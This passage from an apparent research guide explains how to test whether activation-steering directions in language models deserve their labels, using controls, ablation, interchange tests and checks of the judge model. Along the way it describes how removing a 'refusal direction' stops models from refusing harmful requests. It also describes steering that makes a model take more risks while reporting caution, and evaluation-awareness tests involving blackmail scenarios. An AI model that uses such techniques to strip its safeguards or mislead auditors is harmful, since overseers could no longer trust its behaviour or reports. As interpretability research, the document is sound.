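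Plotting the outcome against the steering strength α gives a dose curve. The best evidence for a label is a steady rise over a range of strengths at which the text is still fluent and random directions of the same length have little effect. This range may be narrow, and in the tests reported in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, it shrank as models got larger, so a strength chosen on a small model may not suit a larger one. A dose curve can also answer the objection that a direction failed only because the steering was too weak.

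Researchers should measure a steered model's fluency separately. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports steering Qwen3-14B with vectors up to 1.5 times as long as the activations. None of the 1,120 responses was empty or repetitive, and the median length stayed between 2,666 and 2,729 characters. These checks show that the text did not collapse, but they would miss fluent but wrong responses, so researchers should also ask the steered model ordinary questions with known answers.

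Another common measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A sharp rise in perplexity suggests broken text. But a response that repeats one phrase can have a low perplexity because it is very predictable, so repetition needs a separate check.

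### Measuring effects against random directions

Even a harmless-looking push can change an answer, so Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions. They express effects in control standard deviations, the number of standard deviations between a swing and the average random swing. Suppose that a labelled direction has a swing of 6.0 on the card task, and that the random directions have a mean swing of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The effect is

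(6.0 − 0.2) / 0.9 = 6.4 control standard deviations

A swing of 6.0 is also large in absolute terms. For example, the probability of turning over more than half the cards could be 5% when the researcher subtracts the direction and 95% when the researcher adds it. But if the swings from random directions had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 0.9, the same swing would be only 1.5 control standard deviations, and the researcher could not attribute it to the label.

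Kocielnik and colleagues count an effect only if it exceeds 3.5 control standard deviations in the intended direction. The exact cut-off, 3.499, matches the 1% critical value of Student's t distribution for a sample of eight. A strict cut-off is sensible because eight control directions give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the control effects are normally distributed and their measured standard deviation is 0.9, the true value could easily be between 0.6 and 1.8. About 4% of useless directions would pass a cut-off of 2, compared with 0.5% at 3.5.

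### Self-report and behaviour

The two kinds of outcome gave nearly opposite answers about which directions control risk-taking. The table shows the median effects in control standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (BFI-44) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
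| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions or profiles passed the random control in none of 40 behavioural tests, where each test combines one method, one model and one task. They passed it in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests. Their average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control standard deviations at every strength from α = 0.5 to 8, so stronger steering would probably not have helped. "Describes itself as a risk-taker" is therefore a more accurate label for these directions than "takes risks". A researcher who had used only questionnaires would have concluded that they control risk-taking.

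Directions built from the model's own choices passed all 16 behavioural tests but had little effect on self-report. The label "risk-taking" isn't justified for them either, because they kept only 7% of their effect when tested on the other task. For example, a direction built from card choices hardly changed how far the model would pump a balloon. The model presumably turned over more cards when the odds were better, so this direction could represent favourable odds or a large number of cards.

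"Risk-taking" may not be one thing, so there might be no single direction that could pass both kinds of test. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which different questionnaires agreed with each other, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. A direction that fails on behaviour may therefore still be a good measure of what the questionnaires measure, but its label has to say that this is what it measures.

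The researchers also combined a direction B that changes choices with a direction S that changes self-report:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length one

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. With s = +1, choices and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering can therefore make a model choose riskier options while describing itself as more cautious, which would mislead an auditor who relied on the questionnaire.

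### Removing a rival explanation

Task instructions seemed to control both choices and self-report, passing 11 of 16 behavioural tests and 24 of 32 questionnaire tests. But "Flip as many cards as possible" also tells the model to pick a large number. To find out how much this matters, a researcher can build a direction r for the rival explanation, such as "large quantities", scale it to length one and remove it from the steering direction:

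v' = v − (v·r)r

The result is at right angles to r, so this step is called orthogonalisation. Steering with v' no longer pushes the activations along r at the point where the researcher adds it. The retention is the share of the effect that remains:

retention = swing with v' / swing with v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (0, 1). Each unit of the first number adds 2 to the swing, and each unit of the second adds 6, so the original swing is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0. Removing r from v leaves v' = (0.6, 0), with a swing of 1.2 and a retention of 20%. If the researcher stretches v' back to length one, the swing becomes 2.0 and the retention 33%. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether they stretched v'.

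Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions at once, covering task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. Rival directions often overlap, so they first made the twelve orthogonal to avoid subtracting any shared part twice. Task instructions retained 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), and removing the quantity directions caused most of the loss. The remaining effect did not pass the random control at any strength. Directions from the model's own choices retained 74% of their effect.

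Low retention does not prove the original label was wrong. In the card task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so removing "large quantities" may also remove part of the risk-taking, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. A task in which the riskier option is the smaller number would better distinguish this overlap from a wrong label.

High retention can also mislead, because it applies only to the rivals that the researcher removed. Even with the right rivals, the result depends on whether the researcher removes them separately or together. The directions from descriptions of a risk-taker retained an average of 72% of their effect on self-report when the researchers removed the other sources one at a time, but only 7% when they removed them all, apparently because each source could make up for the loss of another.

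A quicker check is to measure the angle between the labelled direction and its rival. Even two estimates of the same direction differ slightly, because each depends on a limited set of examples. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* therefore compares the cosine between directions for hiding harmless and harmful instructions with the highest cosine the data would allow. In two Qwen models, the cosine was at this maximum, so the two labels referred to effectively one direction. In MiniMax-M2.5 it was lower, and the two directions were similar but distinguishable.

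When a steering vector is the difference between two groups, its effect can come from moving towards one group or away from the other. One experiment tested whether the vector from *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* causes bad behaviour by steering towards an automated grader or away from a human one. The experimenters built a separate "human grader" direction, and steering towards it reduced misaligned behaviour in a test scenario. This suggests that moving away from human review explains at least part of the original effect.

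### Comparing directions of equal length

Random vectors are a weak control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the difference in activations between two sets of real texts tends to lie along directions of high variance, while a random vector mostly doesn't. Later layers may therefore respond more strongly to a vector derived from real texts on any topic than to a random vector of the same length.

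*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish, and a Qwen model had to change present-tense verbs into the past tense. The researchers added each vector to prompts whose examples had the wrong answers, and measured how far the vector moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the vector produced the same gain as copying in the activations for the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

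In Llama, the "past tense" function vector scored 0.824. Four other directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect was specific to the vector. In Qwen, the vector scored 0.544, above a random direction (0.175) but below the three other directions (0.612 to 0.665). Two of these came from the same task, so their higher scores do not count against the label. But the third was the function vector for a different task, and it moved the answers further than the "past tense" vector did.

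*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) makes this kind of comparison systematic. Its competing-target test uses the same recipe and data to build vectors for two rival targets, then scores both targets on every response. The specificity of a vector is its effect on its own target minus the rival vector's effect on that target. Suppose one vector is for an ethics of consequences and the other for an ethics of duty, and that they have these effects:

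| | Consequences score | Duty score |
|---|---|---|
| "Consequences" vector | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| "Duty" vector | +1.9 | +2.1 |

Both vectors appear to work, but the specificities are only 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 and 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. Nearly all of the effect is a shift towards ethical reasoning in general. This invented example resembles the paper's main finding that vectors for competing ethical frameworks are interchangeable.

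### Control vectors in tests of evaluation awareness

The choice of control matters for safety testing. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, developers want to know how it would behave otherwise. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the strong evaluation awareness of Claude Opus 4.6 as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, using SAE features and pairs of statements that a scenario was real or fictional. After steering, the model's outputs stated less often that it was being tested.

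A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, reports that a control vector built from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or top shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", the model did not resort to blackmail and often stated that it was in an evaluation. Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect.

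If a vector about bookshelves changes the blackmail rate, the rate responds to many kinds of steering, and a change in it is weak evidence that another vector represents evaluation awareness. A control is meant to detect this, so Smith's article is wrong to conclude that unrelated vectors are a poor baseline. According to the article, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more evidence.

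A researcher could build 19 control vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences and rank them together with the labelled vector by how much each one changes behaviour, in either direction. If the labelled vector were no different from the controls, it would come first only one time in 20, or one time in nine with eight controls. Averaging the controls' effects would hide how much they change behaviour, because vectors like the bookshelf one can push it either way and the effects would largely cancel.

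It also helps to test steering on a model whose correct behaviour is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. The researchers could therefore check whether steering produced the deployment behaviour, and it did.

### Looking for side effects

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) sets three requirements for directions meant to make a model refuse or disagree. Steering should increase the behaviour on relevant prompts, leave it rare on unrelated prompts, and hardly change perplexity. A direction that makes the model refuse everything would meet the first requirement but fail the second. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader check by measuring the effects of steering on seven aspects of safety with 17 datasets.

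The same idea can expose a general bias towards one answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers added concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1's activations and asked the model whether it noticed them. The vectors might simply have made the model more likely to say yes, so the researchers also added them during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

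Side effects can occur even when two directions do not overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two traits. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The training alone did not make the model show either trait. They then steered the model towards one trait and checked for the other, a method they call cross activation steering. Steering towards rubber-duck explanations made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of responses. For the other two characters, the second trait appeared in up to 60% and 90% of responses. The second trait did not appear when they steered a model that had not been trained on the documents.

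Hahm and colleagues then orthogonalised each steering vector against the direction for the second trait. At the layers and strengths that, in a search, produced the second trait most often, it still appeared in 60% to 80% of responses. Each rate apparently rests on only ten questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trait never appeared without steering. Later layers must therefore be able to connect the two traits without an overlap at the point of steering. The "rubber duck" label passed the usual test, since steering produced rubber-duck explanations in every response, and only a check for an apparently unrelated behaviour revealed the second trait.

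### Checking the judge

Researchers often have a language model score the steered answers, as in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods. That model may count every "perhaps" as uncertainty, as GPT-4o may have done when it produced the labels in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports two useful checks on its panel of two judges. Steering with a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength moved the judges' scores by only about 0.007, so the scores did not change in response to just any steering. This control covered only six settings and one random seed. The researchers also compared the wording of the judges' instructions for different behaviours. Similar wording explained only a few per cent of the pattern of side effects, so the judges were probably not just confusing behaviours with similar descriptions.

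A second judge model can catch errors specific to the first. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rescore the responses from their main fine-tuning experiment, with consistent results. But several models may share a bias towards treating "perhaps" as a sign of uncertainty, so a researcher should also test the judge on human-labelled answers. These should include cautiously worded answers from a model that reliably answers the question correctly, and unhedged guesses from one that doesn't. The researcher should not tell the judge which answers came from a steered model.

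One check on specificity needs no judge. If the researcher always takes the model's most likely token, each vector produces one fixed response per prompt. When the labelled vector and its rival produce the same response, no judge can distinguish them on that prompt. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* uses this to set an upper limit on average specificity. If 70% of the response pairs are identical, the average cannot exceed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, however the judge scores the rest.

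### What a passed test leaves open

An average effect can hide many failures. If steering raises the score by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on 40, the average is still +1.4. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better vectors will not entirely solve this problem. They split a steering vector into a part that points towards the desired output for a particular input and a sideways part, which can help or hinder depending on which other concepts the input involves. Researchers can predict the size of the sideways part from the activations but, under the paper's assumptions, not its effect. They should therefore report the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction as well as the average.

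Steering may also promote particular words without changing the state that the label names. Shih and colleagues changed which words stood for which answers in a task, but kept the task itself the same. The unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the effect of the function vectors did not reverse to match, and part of it remained tied to the original words.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues did change a model's internal state. They trained a Qwen model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its internal representation of that state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly.

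A similar test for an "uncertainty" label would steer the model and vary the options available to it. If the label is right, the steered model should look up the answer when it has a search tool, and decline to answer when it has no tool and a mistake would have serious consequences. A direction that only promotes cautious words would make the model add "perhaps" in both situations.

A model might also react to the steering itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had steered them. The best one detected steering towards new concepts 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. The result doesn't show that models without this training notice steering, but it means that a steered model's behaviour could partly be a response to an unusual internal state, particularly in tests of evaluation awareness.

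Finally, steering may work only at strengths far outside the model's normal range. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations for the correct and incorrect prompts. When the vectors were scaled down to that natural difference, scores fell from 0.544 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.824 to 0.017 in Llama. The experiment covered one task and one layer in each model, and the models may represent the task elsewhere. Even so, if steering fails at the natural size, its success at 77 times that size is poor evidence that the unsteered model uses the direction.

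## Testing whether the model uses the direction, and whether it is the only one

Steering shows what a model does when someone changes its activations, which may differ from how it normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the difference with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. Suppose x measures the network's uncertainty and the output measures how much it hedges.

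| Internal number | Does it track x? | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | None | None |
| Second | No, it is always 0 | Output rises by 2 | None |
| Third | Yes | Output rises by 1 | Output falls to 0 |

Only the third number passes all three tests. A researcher who relied on a steering test would pick the second number, because changing it has the largest effect on hedging. But the second number stays at zero unless someone changes it, so the network never uses it to hedge. Adding to it is sufficient for hedging but not necessary.

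Large models can behave similarly. Shih and colleagues edited their Qwen model's hidden state directly and also tried to change it with a function vector. The function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay along the directions they had edited. Later layers might convert the function vector into the same internal state, but this result doesn't show that they do.

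### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without the direction. The simplest version sets the projection to zero, which can be a large change. Suppose hedged answers have an average projection of 11 and confident answers average 9. Setting every projection to 0 moves the activations by about 10, although the groups are only 2 apart. Setting every projection to the overall average of 10 removes the same difference with a much smaller change.

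*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) applied the second version to a direction that separates English from Chinese. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards English at layer 18 cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.001, while a random vector of the same length only reduced it to 0.866. Ablating the direction in early and middle layers left the share close to 0.890. Only ablation at the final layer had a large effect, reducing the share to 0.176. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation of language, but does not call it strictly necessary. Ablating directions for uncertainty also tends to have weaker effects than steering with them.

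If ablating a direction does not change the behaviour, the model may not use that direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere and restore it in a later layer. Makelov and colleagues also point to research in which normally inactive backup components took over after an ablation. Removing a direction at every layer, as Li and colleagues did with their "valence" direction, is therefore a stronger test than removing it at one layer.

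A successful ablation needs a control, because removing part of an activation can damage the model, and that damage could explain the effect. A random direction is a poor control because removing it changes very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it typically captures only 1/64 of an activation's length. A fairer control is a direction from an unrelated contrast set, chosen so that activations vary about as much along it as along the direction being tested.

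### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known case in which the results of adding and ablating a direction agree. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions. They then used separate examples to choose the best candidate, which stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

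Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen direction on new instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore call it both necessary and sufficient for refusal. These results are much better evidence that the models use the direction than steering alone would be, because removing it at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it.

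The name "refusal" is less certain, because the two groups of instructions differed in how harmful they were. When steered, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may therefore represent harmfulness, which then leads the model to refuse. Later researchers have reported separate directions for detecting harm and for refusing.

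Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, built 11 directions from different kinds of request, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of the 11 made this model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. At such high rates, counting refusals can hardly distinguish the directions, but the wording of the refusals did differ. For example, the model stressed that it isn't human when steered along a direction built from requests that treated it as a person.

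The directions differed more under ablation. Ablating the direction built from one set of unsafe requests stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model, while ablating one built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%. (The first range is uncertain because the paper's text describes a much larger effect than its table does.) The mixed direction's success shows that an ablation may fail because the direction was poorly estimated. If Joad and colleagues had tried only the first direction, they might have concluded that no single direction mattered much.

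In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that follow an instruction to refuse everything. They tested one, two, three and five directions at a time in a Llama and a Qwen model. One direction was enough to cause and suppress refusals of harmful requests, but even five were not enough for the instructed refusals. Ablation had little effect in Llama and made the answers less coherent in Qwen.

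This second result does not prove that obeying an instruction to refuse involves more than five directions. Wang and colleagues took the activations from the last token of finished answers, so their directions may represent having just refused rather than being about to refuse. They also ablated only the middle third of the layers, so later layers could still use the instruction. Still, the experiment shows that a direction which passes both tests for one kind of refusal may fail them for another, so its label should say which kind it applies to.

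### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

Removing one direction can leave much of the labelled information behind. In the earlier example of hedged and confident answers, the best linear probe pointed along (1, −0.9). After a researcher removes that direction, the two groups still differ by d = 0.49 along the remaining direction, so a second probe could partly separate them.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information more thoroughly:

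1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than chance.
4. Run the model with the altered activations and measure how its behaviour changes.

According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026), Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much the probed property mattered to the model's task. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. This matters because removing 50 directions can harm a model whatever those directions represent.

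Erasure also removes anything that usually accompanies the property. If uncertain answers in the training data are also polite, the probes will detect politeness and the procedure will erase it too. A researcher should therefore predict how the model's behaviour will change before erasing anything. For example, a model without information about its uncertainty should ask for help equally often on easy and hard questions. A general drop in quality would not support the label. If the behaviour does not change, the model could still be using information that a linear probe cannot detect.

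### Swapping one component between two runs

An interchange test replaces the projection in one run with the projection from another. If p_A and p_B are the projections in runs A and B, the new activation for run B is

h_B' = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Suppose the activation's projection onto the direction is 6 in run A, where the model is uncertain, and 2 in run B, where it is certain. The swap raises the projection in run B to 6 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model uses the direction as the label implies, its output in run B should now include a request for help, and the opposite swap should remove the request from run A. Unlike steering, the swap uses only projections that occur naturally. The two prompts should differ only in the labelled property, or the swap may transfer something else.

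After a successful swap, researchers can look for the later component that depends on the new value. Shih and colleagues did this for their edits to the hidden state. In one version of the task, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, but in the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%.

### The subspace patching illusion

A swap can succeed even when the model does not use the direction. Suppose x is 1 in one run of the tiny network at the start of this section and 5 in another, so the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two numbers. The projections differ by 2.83, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the first run. Its internal numbers become (3, 2, 1) and its output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the direction carried x to the output.

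The model does not use this direction. Only the first number differs between the runs, and only the second affects the output. Patching along a direction that combines them uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person to whom John gives something. The model usually gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and earlier researchers had found that it relies on a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping the activations' components along it between prompts produces the intended output. They applied this method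 to the residual stream after layer 8 and to the internal activations of that layer's MLP, which had seemed to play little part in the task.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name (100% means no preference remained) and how often the model then predicted the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
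|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, but swapping the whole activation, which contains that direction, did not. Most of the effect also disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. The same check on the residual-stream direction reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which suggests that the model does use that direction.

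Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a direction the model really uses. In the tiny network, the third number carries x to the output, but only part of its direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), lies along the output weights. Swapping along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues, however, stretch that part back to length one. Wu and colleagues state that this would make the problem worse, but here it restores the output to 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so their broader objection still holds in this network, where the check cannot expose the illusion. The check may be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

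Wu and colleagues also argue that an accuracy of 4.2% means the search found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference, because several components may share a task and it may be that none can change the prediction alone. The typical preference for the correct name was about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would leave it at roughly 6 to 1. This effect is real but much too small to support the claim that the model uses the direction.

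The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard such effects as ordinary in networks, whose activations naturally vary in ways that later weights do not pass on. Both they and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the signal about name order in the residual stream and little sign of it in the MLP. A researcher who finds a direction by optimising a swap should therefore also swap the whole activation, and test the direction on prompts not used in the search.

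### Why steering cannot identify a unique direction

Even if a direction passes these tests, other directions may pass them too. Suppose a model's output equals the first of two internal numbers. Adding (1, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (1, 5), because the second number has no effect. Steering cannot distinguish the two vectors, although they are 79 degrees apart.

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) measure very different things. When both are scaled to length one, the activation (3, 0) has projections of 3 and 0.6 onto them, while (0, 3) has projections of 0 and 2.9. If the first coordinate represents uncertainty and the second represents answer length, a monitor based on (1, 5) would mostly measure length. Ablation also distinguishes the two directions. Starting from (3, 0), removing (1, 0) reduces the output from 3 to 0, but removing (1, 5) reduces it only to 2.9.

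For a larger model, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each number in the activation. If a vector n has no effect on the output, then Jn = 0 and

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

The vectors n that satisfy this form the null space of J. Adding any of them to a steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged. In real models this is only approximately true and works best for small pushes, and n must have no effect on any of the prompts. The argument also doesn't settle whether a single direction produces the whole effect, since the vector (1, 5) steers the output only because of its (1, 0) component.

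Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, from 50 prompt pairs each. They then added a random perpendicular vector to each one and compared the steered answers with those from the original vector. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The average for every trait was below 0.2, a common threshold for a negligible difference.

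Other tests in the paper gave larger differences. With 50 random vectors, the average d was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. In a test with different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but calculating d already involves dividing by that variation.

### How much the experiment shows

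The main test is much easier to pass than it seems, because the altered vector is the original plus a random vector, so it still contains all of the original. If the two are equally long, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original but pushes just as far along the original direction. The paper describes the random vectors as having length one, so if the original had length 10, the sum would be less than 6 degrees away. The result shows that steering tolerates added noise. Showing that the original direction isn't unique would require a second vector that works without containing it.

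Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference of means with a first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the steered answers differed by a d of only 0.19. They present this as their most striking evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. But the answers would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. Suppose that positive sentiment averages 0.50 without steering, and that scores have a standard deviation of 0.16. Averages of 0.80 and 0.77 under the two vectors would give a d of 0.19, but so would averages of 0.52 and 0.49. Only the first result would show that both vectors work. The paper gives no unsteered scores for these pairs of vectors, so readers can't tell which case applies.

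The paper's logit measurements are better evidence of whether the random vectors lie in the null space. If they did, adding them would hardly change the model's next-token scores. In Qwen, adding a random vector to the steering vector changed the scores by 85% to 105% as much as adding the steering vector to the unsteered model did. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%. The random vectors therefore had large effects on the scores, even if the trait classifiers did not detect those effects.

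Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Simple geometry predicts much of this. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, adding the random vector makes a change of length 1, while replacing the steering vector makes a change of length √2, a ratio of 0.71. The measured ratios of logit changes were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so geometry alone may not explain the Llama results.

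The researchers also estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary, and counted only 57 to 63 important dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama. But how much a dimension varies is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. In the tiny network, the second number never varies but has the largest effect. The mathematical argument is still a good reason not to call a steering vector unique, but these experiments add little to it.

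### What "the" direction can mean

"The uncertainty direction" could mean the direction that best predicts uncertainty, the one that changes hedging most when a vector of a given length is added along it, or the one whose removal stops the model from asking for help. These may be different directions. Unless tests have ruled out alternatives, "an uncertainty direction" is more accurate.

The strongest evidence that a direction is not the only one comes from finding different directions that separately control the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that three methods of building a direction all gave good control over refusals of harmful requests in Qwen. They do not report the angles between these directions, so the directions might share one component that produces the effect. A researcher can check this by removing the first direction from the second and repeating the addition and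 ablation tests with what remains. If the remainder still works, the model has at least two ways to produce the behaviour. Nearly perpendicular directions that both change backtracking may be an example.

When single directions each capture only part of the behaviour, a subspace (all combinations of several directions) is the better unit. Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably causes and suppresses a behaviour, after which adding more helps little. Up to that number, each added direction should make it easier both to cause and to suppress the behaviour, while the answers stay coherent. Comparing the results with those from the same number of directions from unrelated contrast sets would show whether the improvement is specific to the behaviour's directions, since removing more directions always removes more information.

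A count of principal components cannot replace this test. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This suggests that one direction could miss part of the behaviour, but some of the extra components may reflect the topics of the requests.

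A subspace is also harder to monitor than a single direction, because it has no single projection that rises and falls with the behaviour. The length of the activation's component within the subspace has no sign, so it cannot distinguish "more uncertain" from "less uncertain". A monitor has to combine the separate projections, for example with a linear probe, and the combined score then has to be tested for whether it tracks the behaviour, as a single direction's projection would be.

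## Reasoning depth

A direction labelled "reasoning depth" usually comes from comparing long reasoning traces with short ones, or hard questions with easy ones. Steering along it makes the model write more before it answers, but a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain deeper reasoning. The label could refer to at least five things, each measured differently.

| Possible meaning | Measurement |
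|---|---|
| Amount of reasoning text | Tokens between the markers that open and close the reasoning |
| Number of steps | Steps in the trace, counting repeated steps once |
| Effort matched to difficulty | How closely the length of each trace follows what the problem needs |
| Reasoning as opposed to recall | Accuracy on altered versions of familiar problems, compared with the originals |
| Work done inside the network | How many layers it takes for the prediction of each token to settle |

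### Predicting the length before reasoning starts

The best-known evidence concerns how much text a model writes while reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models questions from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and recorded the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to predict the number of reasoning tokens. On the other 10%, its predictions had a correlation of over 0.8 with the actual numbers.

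Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. But models write more on harder questions, so a probe that only detected difficulty would also predict length well. The paper pools all five difficulty levels and has no text-only baseline. A high correlation between predicted and actual length among questions of the same difficulty level would be better evidence of planning.

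To find a direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the averages for levels 2 to 5. The four differences had pairwise cosines of about 0.99 and grew longer with difficulty. Because they share a baseline, their cosines would be about 0.5 even if the five averages were unrelated. The observed cosines are far higher, but all four differences would also reflect anything else unusual about level 1 questions, such as being shorter. Differences between neighbouring levels would avoid this problem.

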